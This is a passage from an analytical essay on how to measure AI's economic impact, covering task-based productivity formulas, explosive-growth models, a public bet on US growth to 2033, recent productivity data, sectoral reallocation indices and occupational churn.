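Most of the low forecasts come from one short formula. Daron Acemoglu used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it the same year in *AI and Growth*. It belongs to a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and either people or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper. If bookkeeping accounts for 2 per cent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 per cent fewer resources.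 Adding up all such savings gives:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Economists know the general result behind this as Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu built up the two terms from four inputs:

- AI could do or assist with 20 per cent of US tasks, weighted by their share of GDP. Economists call these tasks "exposed".
- Firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of the exposed tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
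- AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of each task it affects.
- Labour accounts for about 57 per cent of total cost, so the saving on total cost is 15.4 per cent.

Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15.4 per cent gives 0.71 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator built around the formula, uses a labour share of 53.5 per cent for Acemoglu's estimate and gets 0.66 per cent. Acemoglu thought 0.71 per cent might be too high because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. After allowing for harder tasks, he expected less than 0.53 per cent.

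Aghion and Bunel got 6.8 per cent from the same formula. Changing Acemoglu's inputs to theirs one at a time, with the labour share at 57 per cent throughout, shows where the difference comes from:

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.6% |
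| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 40% | 6.8% |

The share of tasks that AI affects matters most, rising from 4.6 to 30 per cent, while the saving on each task is only about one and a half times as large. Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20 per cent comes from a 2023 study and now looks too low, because AI systems have become much more capable since then. The second input is harder to judge, because firms can be slow to use a capability even when it would be profitable.

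The threefold threshold requires a first-order gain of 22 log points, and even 6.8 per cent is less than a third of that. The gain would be large enough if, for example, half of all costs in the economy fell by 43 per cent. In terms of the four inputs, firms could reach it by automating three-quarters of all work and saving half the labour cost of that work. With Aghion and Bunel's figures for exposure and adoption, no saving would be large enough. AI would affect 30 per cent of tasks, and the labour in those tasks makes up only 17 per cent of total costs, so the formula gives a gain of 17 per cent even if AI does the work for free.

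The formula becomes unreliable at this size because it is a first-order approximation, which holds each task's share of costs at its starting value. If half of all costs fall by 43 per cent, total costs fall by 21.5 per cent, and the same resources then produce 27 per cent more, which exceeds the target of 24 per cent. If producers have to combine tasks in fixed proportions, a cost reduction of 39 per cent in half the tasks is enough to reach the target. If the elasticity of substitution is one, so that each task keeps a constant share of spending, 35 per cent is enough because producers use more of the tasks that have become cheaper. The formula can also overstate the gain. For the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the simple product is 14.4 per cent by 2030, against 13.4 per cent in the full model.

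The estimates differ enormously if AI makes half of all tasks free. The first-order formula gives a gain of 50 per cent. With fixed proportions, output doubles, provided that everyone AI displaces can move to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of one, the gain has no upper limit. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a much smaller gain in an illustrative case where AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. GDP rises by 19 per cent because the remaining work limits output, and that gain would take a few decades to arrive.

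The formula also counts only savings on tasks that people already do, so a new drug or a new industry adds nothing to the total, and better inputs can't fix this. Once firms have automated every task worth automating, the gain stops. A low result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could permanently speed up growth, since the method leaves out the inventions that would do it.

### Machines that replace workers

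Forecasts of double-digit growth rely on the mechanism in Nordhaus's model, in which machines replace workers and the income from those machines pays for more of them. In an ordinary economy where capital earns 40 per cent of income, doubling the stock of machines raises output by only about 32 per cent, because each worker can make use of only so much equipment. If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output. Capital then grows at this rate:

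growth of capital = saving rate × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Full automation would give an economy growth of only 3.3 per cent a year if it saved a quarter of its output, lost 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year, and produced 33 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, as the invented economy of one hundred workers did at the start. Growth of 10 per cent would require 60 cents of output per dollar of capital, and growth of 30 per cent would require $1.40. Replacing every worker is therefore not enough for such rapid growth unless the machines are also very productive for their price. If they wore out as fast as computer chips, at perhaps 20 per cent a year, even 10 per cent growth would require $1.20 of output per dollar of capital.

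More saving would help too. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which growth settles at one rate or the other depending on how saving responds to automation.

Growth accelerates if the machines also improve. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, which pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas. Davidson argues that a similar loop made growth accelerate before 1880, when more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, and that AI could restart it.

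The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept all this as theory. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that a standard textbook model can produce a growth explosion with innocuous-looking numbers. They also expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next ten to fifteen years, because they think five assumptions would all have to hold:

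1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, rather than on things that still need human work or scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, so that technology itself advances explosively.

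People who expect explosive growth disagree about how much of the economy AI would have to automate to produce it. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports simulations in which growth exceeds 20 per cent a year with only 30 per cent of tasks automated. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. An earlier review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, also from Epoch AI, likewise finds that partial automation could produce a short surge in growth if it happened within ten years. These results weaken the case that automation must reach the whole economy, but they make its speed more important. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the simulation model, has said he doesn't predict average US growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years.

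The second assumption is the main point of disagreement. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate and automating 13 per cent makes growth explosive. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, which rules out bottlenecks. By the column's own account, bottlenecks would make the acceleration fade. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, is at the other extreme. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the paper suggests that output will be about 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

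That essay objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its components ten years ago. This is a fair complaint about a forecast that assumes automation will continue at its past pace. But Jones and Tonetti also model AI as a break with the past, using the computer sector, where automation has historically been fast. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will bring faster automation than even the computer sector has seen.

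It isn't clear that all five assumptions are necessary. In a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham summarises, growth reaches about 18 per cent a year if AI automates all work within twenty years, driven by cheap machines replacing scarce labour rather than by automated research. Cyber incidents would have to destroy a lot of output every year to cancel growth of 10 per cent. The assumptions are also connected. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 33 per cent, but AI that could automate research would presumably also make fast automation elsewhere more likely.

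Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, and only then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time implies growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. Moll and Imas propose 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that it isn't a forecast.

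With constant hours and the same capital assumptions as before, growth of 4 to 5 per cent implies TFP growth of about 2.4 to 3 per cent, slightly below the threefold threshold of 3.3 per cent. The baseline of two prominent sceptics of explosive growth therefore nearly meets one published definition of transformative AI. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about Davidson's threshold rather than the lower one.

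### The bet on growth through 2033

Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, agreed on the social network X in mid-August. Moll stakes $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Andrew Ho, on Moll's side, stakes $100,000 against $25,000 from Samuel Albanie and another $100,000 against $25,000 from Tom Cohen. At these 4:1 odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of fast growth is 20 per cent.

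MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. If official statistics include AI systems in the population, the parties will still divide GDP by the number of humans.

MacAskill's side would win the bet if growth were exceptional for one year, even if it then returned to normal. But they would lose if GDP per person grew by 14 per cent a year for seven years, which would multiply it by two and a half. The bet is a clear test of whether an explosion begins by 2033, but it doesn't distinguish a lasting step-up from a brief surge, and MacAskill could lose even if AI easily passed the TFP threshold.

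### Electricity and computers

Earlier general-purpose technologies give some idea of what to expect if AI turns out to be a typical one. Cunningham reports that Aghion and Bunel, besides using the task formula, compared AI with two of these technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the electricity wave of the 1920s in Europe, and 0.8 points if it matched the US computer wave of about 1995 to 2004.

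Over ten years, these boosts would leave productivity about 14 and 8 per cent higher. Neither would triple TFP growth, which would take 2.2 extra percentage points a year. The boost Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023, also in Cunningham's compendium, wouldn't either. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add just under 1.5 points a year for ten years after widespread adoption, roughly the boost it attributes to the electric motor and the personal computer.

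The computer wave also shows that productivity growth can speed up for a decade without changing its long-run trend. By the end of 2004, growth had been faster for long enough that an economist could reasonably have concluded the trend had changed. But growth then slowed, and output per hour rose by only 1.5 per cent a year in the business cycle from late 2007 to late 2019. In retrospect, computers seem to have mostly raised the level of productivity rather than its long-run growth rate.

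Both technologies took a long time to have these effects. Aghion and Bunel put the delay for electricity at about thirty years, and Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms tend to begin around twenty years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted it. AI is spreading faster than that, but a ten-year window starting with the first capable systems could still end before most of the gains arrive.

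Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that growth in output per person has stayed roughly steady for a century and a half, even as major new technologies arrived from time to time. Each technology may have given only a one-off gain, or each may have kept growth going for a few more decades when it would otherwise have slowed. If the second explanation is right, growth would slow without AI, and AI could have a large effect even if measured growth stayed at 1.1 per cent. A threshold based on past growth would miss that effect.

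### US productivity in late 2026

The latest official figures show healthy productivity growth, but it is far below the threshold. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Over the full year it rose by 2.4 per cent. Meeting the threefold threshold would require growth of about 5.5 per cent a year for a decade.

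Quarterly productivity figures are volatile and can be revised substantially. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6 per cent, and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the earlier figure for the year.

Output per hour in the United States has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019. That is 0.8 percentage points faster than in the previous business cycle, a difference that happens to equal Aghion and Bunel's estimate for the computer wave. It is only 0.1 points faster than the average since 1947, so the step-up from the 2010s is noticeable but has only returned growth to its post-war norm.

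The timing makes it hard to credit AI with much of this pickup. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They find that the pickup mostly predates generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. They completed most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

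Brynjolfsson is therefore in a good position to win his bet with Gordon, whatever AI has contributed. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year for nearly seven years, so roughly 0.8 per cent a year from now on would keep the decade's average above 1.8 per cent.

The best evidence for a more optimistic reading is that output per hour in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0 per cent over the year to the third quarter, about twice the rate for nonfarm business as a whole. If large companies are the first to reorganise around AI, gains should appear there. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent over the same year, which weakens the case, though AI that works mainly through computers might help offices before factories. A single year of corporate data can't separate the effect of AI from other causes, and the release doesn't link the increase to AI use.

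Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) estimates that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify technology companies' $1 trillion investment in AI, and warns that the investment could otherwise become the largest misallocation of capital in history. Spending on that scale is good evidence that the companies expect large productivity gains, but much weaker evidence that the gains will follow. In the meantime, building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone uses them profitably.

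## Reallocation between sectors

Data centres also take up builders, electricity and money that other industries could have used. Such a shift is called sectoral reallocation, a change in different industries' shares of employment or output. *Structural Change*, an introduction from the Asian Development Bank Institute, allows either measure, but the two can lead to very different conclusions about AI.

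### The reallocation index

The reallocation index is half the sum of the absolute changes in sector shares between two dates. It equals the fraction of workers (or output) that would have to move to restore the old mix. The sum is halved because it counts every move twice, as a loss in one sector and a gain in another.

In the invented economy of one hundred workers, manufacturing loses two workers, office services lose ten and care gains twelve, while five points of output shift from manufacturing to care. So:

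employment index = ½ × (2 + 10 + 12) = 12 points

output index = ½ × (5 + 0 + 5) = 5 points

Counting workers makes the same decade look more than twice as disruptive. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone proposing a test has to specify which one it uses.

It also has to fix the list of sectors. If the office firms were split into accounting firms, which lost 15 workers, and software companies, which gained 5, the employment index would be 17. Splitting a sector can raise the index or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The index also counts only net changes, so it would stay at zero if ten nurses became builders and ten builders became nurses. *A Measure of Structural Change in Output* (Moore 1978) applied an index of this general kind to Yugoslav industry between 1952 and 1971.

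### Why a sector can shrink as it improves

Suppose that a sector accounts for 20 per cent of spending and AI makes its output ten times cheaper. People will buy more of it, but they may still spend less on it in total. That depends on the elasticity of substitution between its output and everything else:

new share = s × k^(σ−1) ÷ (s × k^(σ−1) + 1 − s)

total output, as a multiple of the old level = (s × k^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

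Here s is the sector's starting share, k is how many times cheaper it becomes, and σ is the elasticity. For simplicity, labour is the only input, everyone earns the same wage, and workers can change sectors freely, so a sector's share of spending equals its share of jobs.

With an elasticity of 0.5, k^(σ−1) is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.063, and adding the 0.8 for everything else gives 0.863. The sector's new share is 0.063 ÷ 0.863, or about 7 per cent, and total output is 0.863^(−2), or 1.34 times its old level.

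| Elasticity of substitution | Sector's share afterwards | Rise in total output | Reallocation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 34% | 13 points |
| 1 (the limit of the formulas) | 20% | 58% | 0 points |
| 2 | 71% | 180% | 51 points |

In the first row, the sector produces 3.7 times as much as before with little more than a third of its workers. The remaining workers move elsewhere and raise output there by 16 per cent. In the last row, cheaper output attracts so much extra spending that the sector comes to make up most of the economy.

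The middle row makes reallocation an awkward test, because total output rises by 58 per cent, more than in the first row, but nobody changes sector.

The gain also has a ceiling if the elasticity is below one. With an elasticity of 0.5, making the sector's output a hundred times cheaper raises total output by 49 per cent, and making it free raises total output by only 56 per cent. By then every worker has left the sector, and production of everything else is limited to what the whole workforce can make.

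For broad sectors, an elasticity somewhat below one seems the better guess, because Nordhaus found that spending shifted slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest. Narrower products often have close substitutes, so their elasticities can be much higher. An AI translation service could take most of the market from human translators while the language industry as a whole shrank relative to the economy.

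### Slow services and bottlenecks

This reasoning goes back to the economist William Baumol, whose *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides the economy into one sector where output per hour grows at a steady rate and another where it does not grow at all. His extreme example of the second is a horn quintet. Half an hour of music takes five players half an hour each, and audiences would object to any attempt to speed it up.

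Wages have to rise at roughly the same pace in both sectors, or workers would eventually leave the one that fell behind. Higher productivity offsets the higher wages in the fast sector but not in the slow one, so the slow sector's costs rise without limit relative to the fast sector's. This is called the Baumol effect, or "cost disease".

What happens next depends on demand. If people divide their spending in constant proportions, no workers move, but the slow sector's output dwindles relative to the fast sector's. If people insist on the same mix of goods as before, workers have to keep moving into the slow sector. Baumol shows that the growth rate of output is then:

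growth = r ÷ (1 + K × e^(rt))

Here r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is time in years, and K is the starting ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. If each sector begins with half the workforce and r is 5 per cent a year, growth starts at 2.5 per cent and falls to 1.9 per cent after ten years and 0.4 per cent after fifty. The slow sector's share of workers rises from 50 per cent to 62 per cent after ten years and 92 per cent after fifty. The share shifts by 12 percentage points in the first decade, while growth slows throughout.

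Baumol thought that an activity's technology largely determines whether its productivity grows quickly or slowly. Teaching was his clear example of slow growth, because classes can't get much larger without getting worse. This is the part of his argument that AI could most easily upset. If AI could teach children well, or robots could nurse the sick, productivity would start to grow quickly in some of the slow sectors, and a forecast based on the old classification would be wrong about which sectors workers would move to.

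The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact, mainly productivity growth, rather than by Karnofsky's historical comparison. It uses Baumol's argument against forecasts of rapid growth. In its example, an economy produces only think-pieces and buildings, and AI makes writing a hundred times faster, yet the economy may only double in size. Doubling is about right if the two sectors start out equal and people want their products in fixed proportions. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the economy would more than triple, so the example assumes quite a severe bottleneck.

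Aghion, Jones and Jones build the same idea into a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, machines make some goods and people make the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between goods is below one. Automating more goods raises the automated share of GDP, but accumulating more machines lowers it because the prices of automated goods fall faster than purchases of them rise.

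In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the goods not yet automated each year. The automated share of GDP starts at zero and levels off at around a third, even though people make an ever smaller fraction of all goods. Goods that were automated early, such as farm products, shrink as a share of GDP, and newly automated goods offset the decline. An index by industry could therefore show a lot of reallocation while the split between human and machine production barely changed.

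Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, but machines and workers had still improved at their historical rates, TFP growth between then and 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. Improving machines at the tasks they already do soon adds little, because the tasks they don't do limit output.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once automation has removed the vast majority of these "weak links", which delays the large gains. A blog reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth at 30 per cent or more by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation. The size of the bottleneck depends on which tasks AI can't yet do, and that list has been shrinking quickly.

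### Reallocation inside the productivity figures

Economists can split the growth of labour productivity into a part that happens within industries and a part that comes from workers moving between them. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, give the version for constant prices:

- The within-industry part multiplies each industry's productivity growth by its starting share of output, and adds up the results.
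- The reallocation part multiplies the change in each industry's share of jobs by its final productivity, relative to the economy's starting average, and adds up the results.

For the invented economy, the 30 per cent rise in labour productivity splits like this:

| | Productivity growth | Within-industry part | Reallocation part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 16% | +4.8 points | −2.3 points |
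| Office services | 73% | +36.7 points | −21.7 points |
| Care | 16% | +3.2 points | +9.3 points |
| Total | 30% | +44.7 points | −14.7 points |

The reallocation part is negative because workers left the sector that was improving fastest. Filippucci and colleagues report that it tends to be negative in historical data too, for the reason Baumol gave. Farming and manufacturing improved quickly and shed workers, many of whom moved into services that improved slowly.

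The OECD's *Shift share decomposition analysis* splits the reallocation part further into a shift effect, which uses each sector's starting productivity, and an interaction effect, which captures whether productivity grew faster or slower in the sectors that gained workers. In the invented economy these are −6.5 and −8.2 points, but the two effects can have opposite signs. Timmer, de Vries and de Vries (2016), in *Patterns of structural change in developing countries*, found that Africa and Latin America gained from workers moving into sectors with above-average productivity, but lost because productivity in those sectors then grew more slowly than average.

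If all hundred workers had stayed in their original sectors, the formula implies that productivity would have risen by 45 per cent rather than 30. This doesn't make the table evidence that reallocation did harm, because the formula holds prices fixed. With forty people still in office services, the economy would be producing far more office work than anyone wanted at the old price, and the price would have to fall.

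In the example of the sector that became ten times cheaper, with an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises by 34 per cent if workers can move freely but only 22 per cent if nobody can move. Without movement, the sector's prices also fall further, and its share of spending drops to about 2 per cent instead of 7. Spending shares shift by nearly 18 points, while employment shares don't change. Strict job protection could therefore keep a very large effect of AI from showing up in an employment index, while considerably reducing the gain in output.

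### How fast American workers have changed sectors

US history gives some idea of a normal pace of reallocation. The table uses standard historical series, rounded to whole percentages. The farm column is a share of all civilian employment and the manufacturing column is a share of nonfarm payroll jobs, so the two can't be added together. Estimates for the earliest years differ by a few percentage points.

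| Year | Farming | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | – |
| 1910 | 33% | – |
| 1920 | 27% | – |
| 1930 | 23% | – |
| 1940 | 20% | – |
| 1950 | 12% | 31% |
| 1960 | 8% | 28% |
| 1970 | 4% | 25% |
| 1980 | 3% | 21% |
| 1990 | 3% | 16% |
| 2000 | 2% | 13% |
| 2010 | 2% | 9% |
| 2020 | – | 9% |

Farming lost about 5 percentage points a decade between 1900 and 1970. It declined fastest in the 1900s and the 1940s, losing about 8 points in each, though war distorted the 1940s figure. Manufacturing lost 3 to 5 points in every decade from 1950 to 2010 and then almost stopped shrinking.

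Jones and Tonetti cite work by Caunedo and Keller, which found that better capital equipment was the main reason workers left agriculture and accounted for a third of the movement into services. Other causes of reallocation include rising incomes, which lead people to spend more on services, and foreign competition, which eliminated many factory jobs in the 2000s.

The full index includes every sector, so it is at least as large as the biggest single change. Across thirteen broad sectors in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll figures, it comes to about 7 points for 2000–10 and about 4 points for 2010–19. Apart from manufacturing, the largest change in the earlier period was a gain of nearly 4 points in private education and health care. AI did not cause that gain, and an ageing population would probably push the same way in the coming decade. The no-AI path for reallocation is therefore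 well above zero.

A decade might count as exceptional if the index, on the same thirteen sectors, reached 15 points, about twice the figure for the 2000s and nearly four times the figure for the 2010s. With roughly 160 million payroll jobs, that would mean a net movement of about 24 million jobs between sectors.

British history also shows how demanding this is. According to the encyclopedia article *Structural transformation*, farming employed roughly 35 per cent of the British population in 1800, 20 per cent in the middle of the century and 10 per cent around 1900. Even in the first country to industrialise, farming's share took half a century to fall by 15 points.

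Any such cut-off is a judgement. Someone could defend 10 points because no recent decade has come close, or 20 because the transition should be unmistakable. But the choice can determine whether a change qualifies. If a sector with a fifth of spending became ten times cheaper within a decade, output would rise by 34 per cent, enough to meet the threefold threshold for TFP. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same change would produce 13 points of reallocation and narrowly fail this test.

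### The data-centre boom

So far, the largest movement plausibly attributable to AI is in investment. The economist Jason Furman estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5 per cent of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that this spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend in the third quarter of 2026.

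The official growth figures reflect the boom. The government first estimated that investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). It later raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, partly because of stronger AI and software investment (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

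Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has been weak. Furman finds that it fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs, spending on factories fell by 22 per cent, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell by 13 per cent. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

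In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says he thinks AI is directly crowding out these other projects. He points to widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, though he adds that deportations have made the shortage worse. He is less sure that AI spending explains the rise in long-term interest rates, which has hurt housing. Some of the fall in other building probably has nothing to do with AI. Factory construction, for example, was falling from a peak that government subsidies had helped create.

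Production has shifted much less than spending, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) attributes 0.37 percentage points of US growth in 2025 to information-processing equipment, up from 0.09 points in 2024. That figure includes imported equipment, which statisticians subtract in a separate line because GDP counts only domestic production. Furman assumes that imports make up 75 per cent of the extra spending, which leaves additional American production of about 0.3 per cent of GDP. In his simulation with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points.

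The buildout could get much larger. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that it will average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the American canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms. Even if American factories made all the equipment and all the spending were new, that would be 3.6 points of reallocation, slightly less than the reallocation of employment in the 2010s, a quiet decade.

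Computer prices fell for decades but rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter, according to Baker. Part of the growth in AI's share of spending therefore comes from higher prices for scarce chips. In the calculation with an elasticity of 2, by contrast, a sector gained share because it had become much cheaper.

An investment boom could still reasonably count as reallocation. Electricians who wire data centres instead of office blocks have moved, and any history of industrialisation would include railway building. But companies build on expectations, so the same workers would have moved even if AI turned out to be nearly useless, and they would then have to move back.

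Workers who make and run AI systems are a better candidate. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people produce AI and firms use it to replace other workers. AI has no effect until it reaches a minimum productivity. Above that level, engineers and some of the workers who compete with AI gradually move into producing it, until AI has taken over all the replaceable work in the rest of the economy. A monopoly producer would slow this process by charging more and hiring fewer people. The model leaves out physical capital, so the movement it describes comes entirely from producing AI and doesn't depend on a temporary construction phase.

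A sensible rule would be to report construction and equipment separately, and count them towards the criterion only if the new mix of industries outlasted the building work. By that rule, AI has caused very little reallocation so far, which fits the small labour-market effects that Carollo and colleagues found. Furman's simulation suggests the present shift could easily reverse. In it, if the boom ended and the related stock-market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

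## Shifts between and within occupations

An accountant who now spends the day checking accounts that AI has drafted is still an accountant, even if hardly any of the old work is left. Anyone using a test based on occupations has to decide whether such a change counts.

### Exposure, tasks, occupations and unemployment

Debates about AI and jobs often run together four different things:

- Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up.
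- Task change is an actual change in what people do at work, or in how they do it.
- The occupational mix is the share of all workers in each occupation.
- Unemployment is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one.

Exposure figures are usually the largest. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, cites research finding that GPT-4, with the software likely to be built around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 per cent of workers. Tawil treats such figures as an upper bound on automation, but the bound applies only to the model studied, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Exposure is close to Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages description, which also concerns what AI could do.

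Employment can grow even in occupations that are highly exposed to AI. Smith (2026) reports in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

Task change is the hardest of the four to observe, because official statistics record job titles, not how people spend the day. Surveys provide some of the missing information. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of how American workers use generative AI in their jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites another in which 46 per cent of adult respondents used large language models at work by mid-2025. But adoption figures are a poor measure of how much work has changed, because someone who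 asks a chatbot to tidy up one email a week could count as a user.

### Large changes inside the same job

Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (working paper G-367, Centre of Policy Studies, Melbourne), simulate how much changes in tasks could differ from changes in occupations. They model Australia after generative AI has spread as far as it profitably can, which they assume takes roughly two decades. For each task in 97 occupations, firms choose the cheapest of three methods: a person without AI, a person with AI, or a machine with AI.

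Accountants and general clerks have almost the same potential for AI assistance in the model, but clerks' tasks are much easier to automate. The table compares each occupation with a projection without AI, in thousands of full workers' worth of labour:

| | Accountants and auditors | General clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for AI assistance (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Potential for automation (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.78 |
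| Labour leaving tasks done without AI | −300 | −286 |
| Labour entering AI-assisted tasks | +209 | +146 |
| Other changes in labour needed per unit of output | −29 | −7 |
| Extra labour needed because output grows | +122 | +85 |
| Net change in employment | +2 | −62 |

The accountants' work changes greatly, but their number stays almost the same. AI lets firms do the same accounting with about 120,000 fewer people, but economic growth then creates demand for about 120,000 more. The clerks lose a similar amount of their old work, but AI-assisted work replaces less of it and demand grows less, so their number falls. Neither exposure to AI nor the change in tasks would have been enough to predict which occupation shrinks.

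Labour equal to 11.2 million of the economy's 17.3 million workers, or roughly two-thirds of current work, moves out of tasks done without AI. The reallocation index can be calculated for occupations in the same way as for industries. Adding up the net changes in all 97 occupations gives about 400,000 workers, or 2.3 points. Using the eight broad groups that Lennox and Dixon also report gives only 1.7 points. A criterion based on job titles would therefore show almost no change, even though most work had changed and GDP was 30 per cent higher.

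The model's assumptions limit movement between occupations. It leaves out unemployment and entirely new occupations. Workers respond only modestly to pay differences when they choose an occupation, so part of the adjustment occurs through wages instead. AI also assists 47 per cent of tasks and fully automates only 9 per cent, largely because of exposure scores that language models produced by rating task descriptions. Lennox and Dixon note that nobody has systematically checked these scores against what firms adopt. If AI were better at working alone than the scores imply, more occupations would probably see results like those for clerks.

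It is also unclear whether the simulated economy undergoes a transformation that the index misses. Its GDP gain is about 1.3 per cent a year over twenty years, and only a third of that comes directly from better ways of doing tasks. TFP growth would fall well short of tripling. The simulation is stronger evidence that the occupational index can't measure task change than that it would fail to detect an industrial revolution.

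In the invented economy of one hundred workers, the index gives the opposite impression. Clerks fall from 40 to 15, technicians rise from 36 to 46 and carers from 24 to 39:

occupational index = ½ × (25 + 10 + 15) = 25 points

The figure of 25 points is about twice the 12 points for employment by sector. It would not change if the remaining technicians did the same work as ten years earlier.

### American occupations since 1880

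The most useful long comparison is in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, by Deming, Ong and Summers (2024). They combine census records from 1880 to 2000 with later household surveys, and sort workers aged 18 to 64 into twenty broad occupation groups. For each decade, they add up the absolute changes in the groups' shares of employment and call the total "churn". Churn is twice the reallocation index because they don't halve the total.

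They find that 1940 to 1970 was the most volatile period on record. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport occupations fell from 15 to 8 per cent as cars replaced railways. Clerical, professional, construction and repair jobs grew. The 1990s and the 2010s were among the calmest decades since 1880, and the 2000s were nearly as calm. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), from a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, also finds that churn was at a historic low by 2015, using a separate series that starts in 1850.

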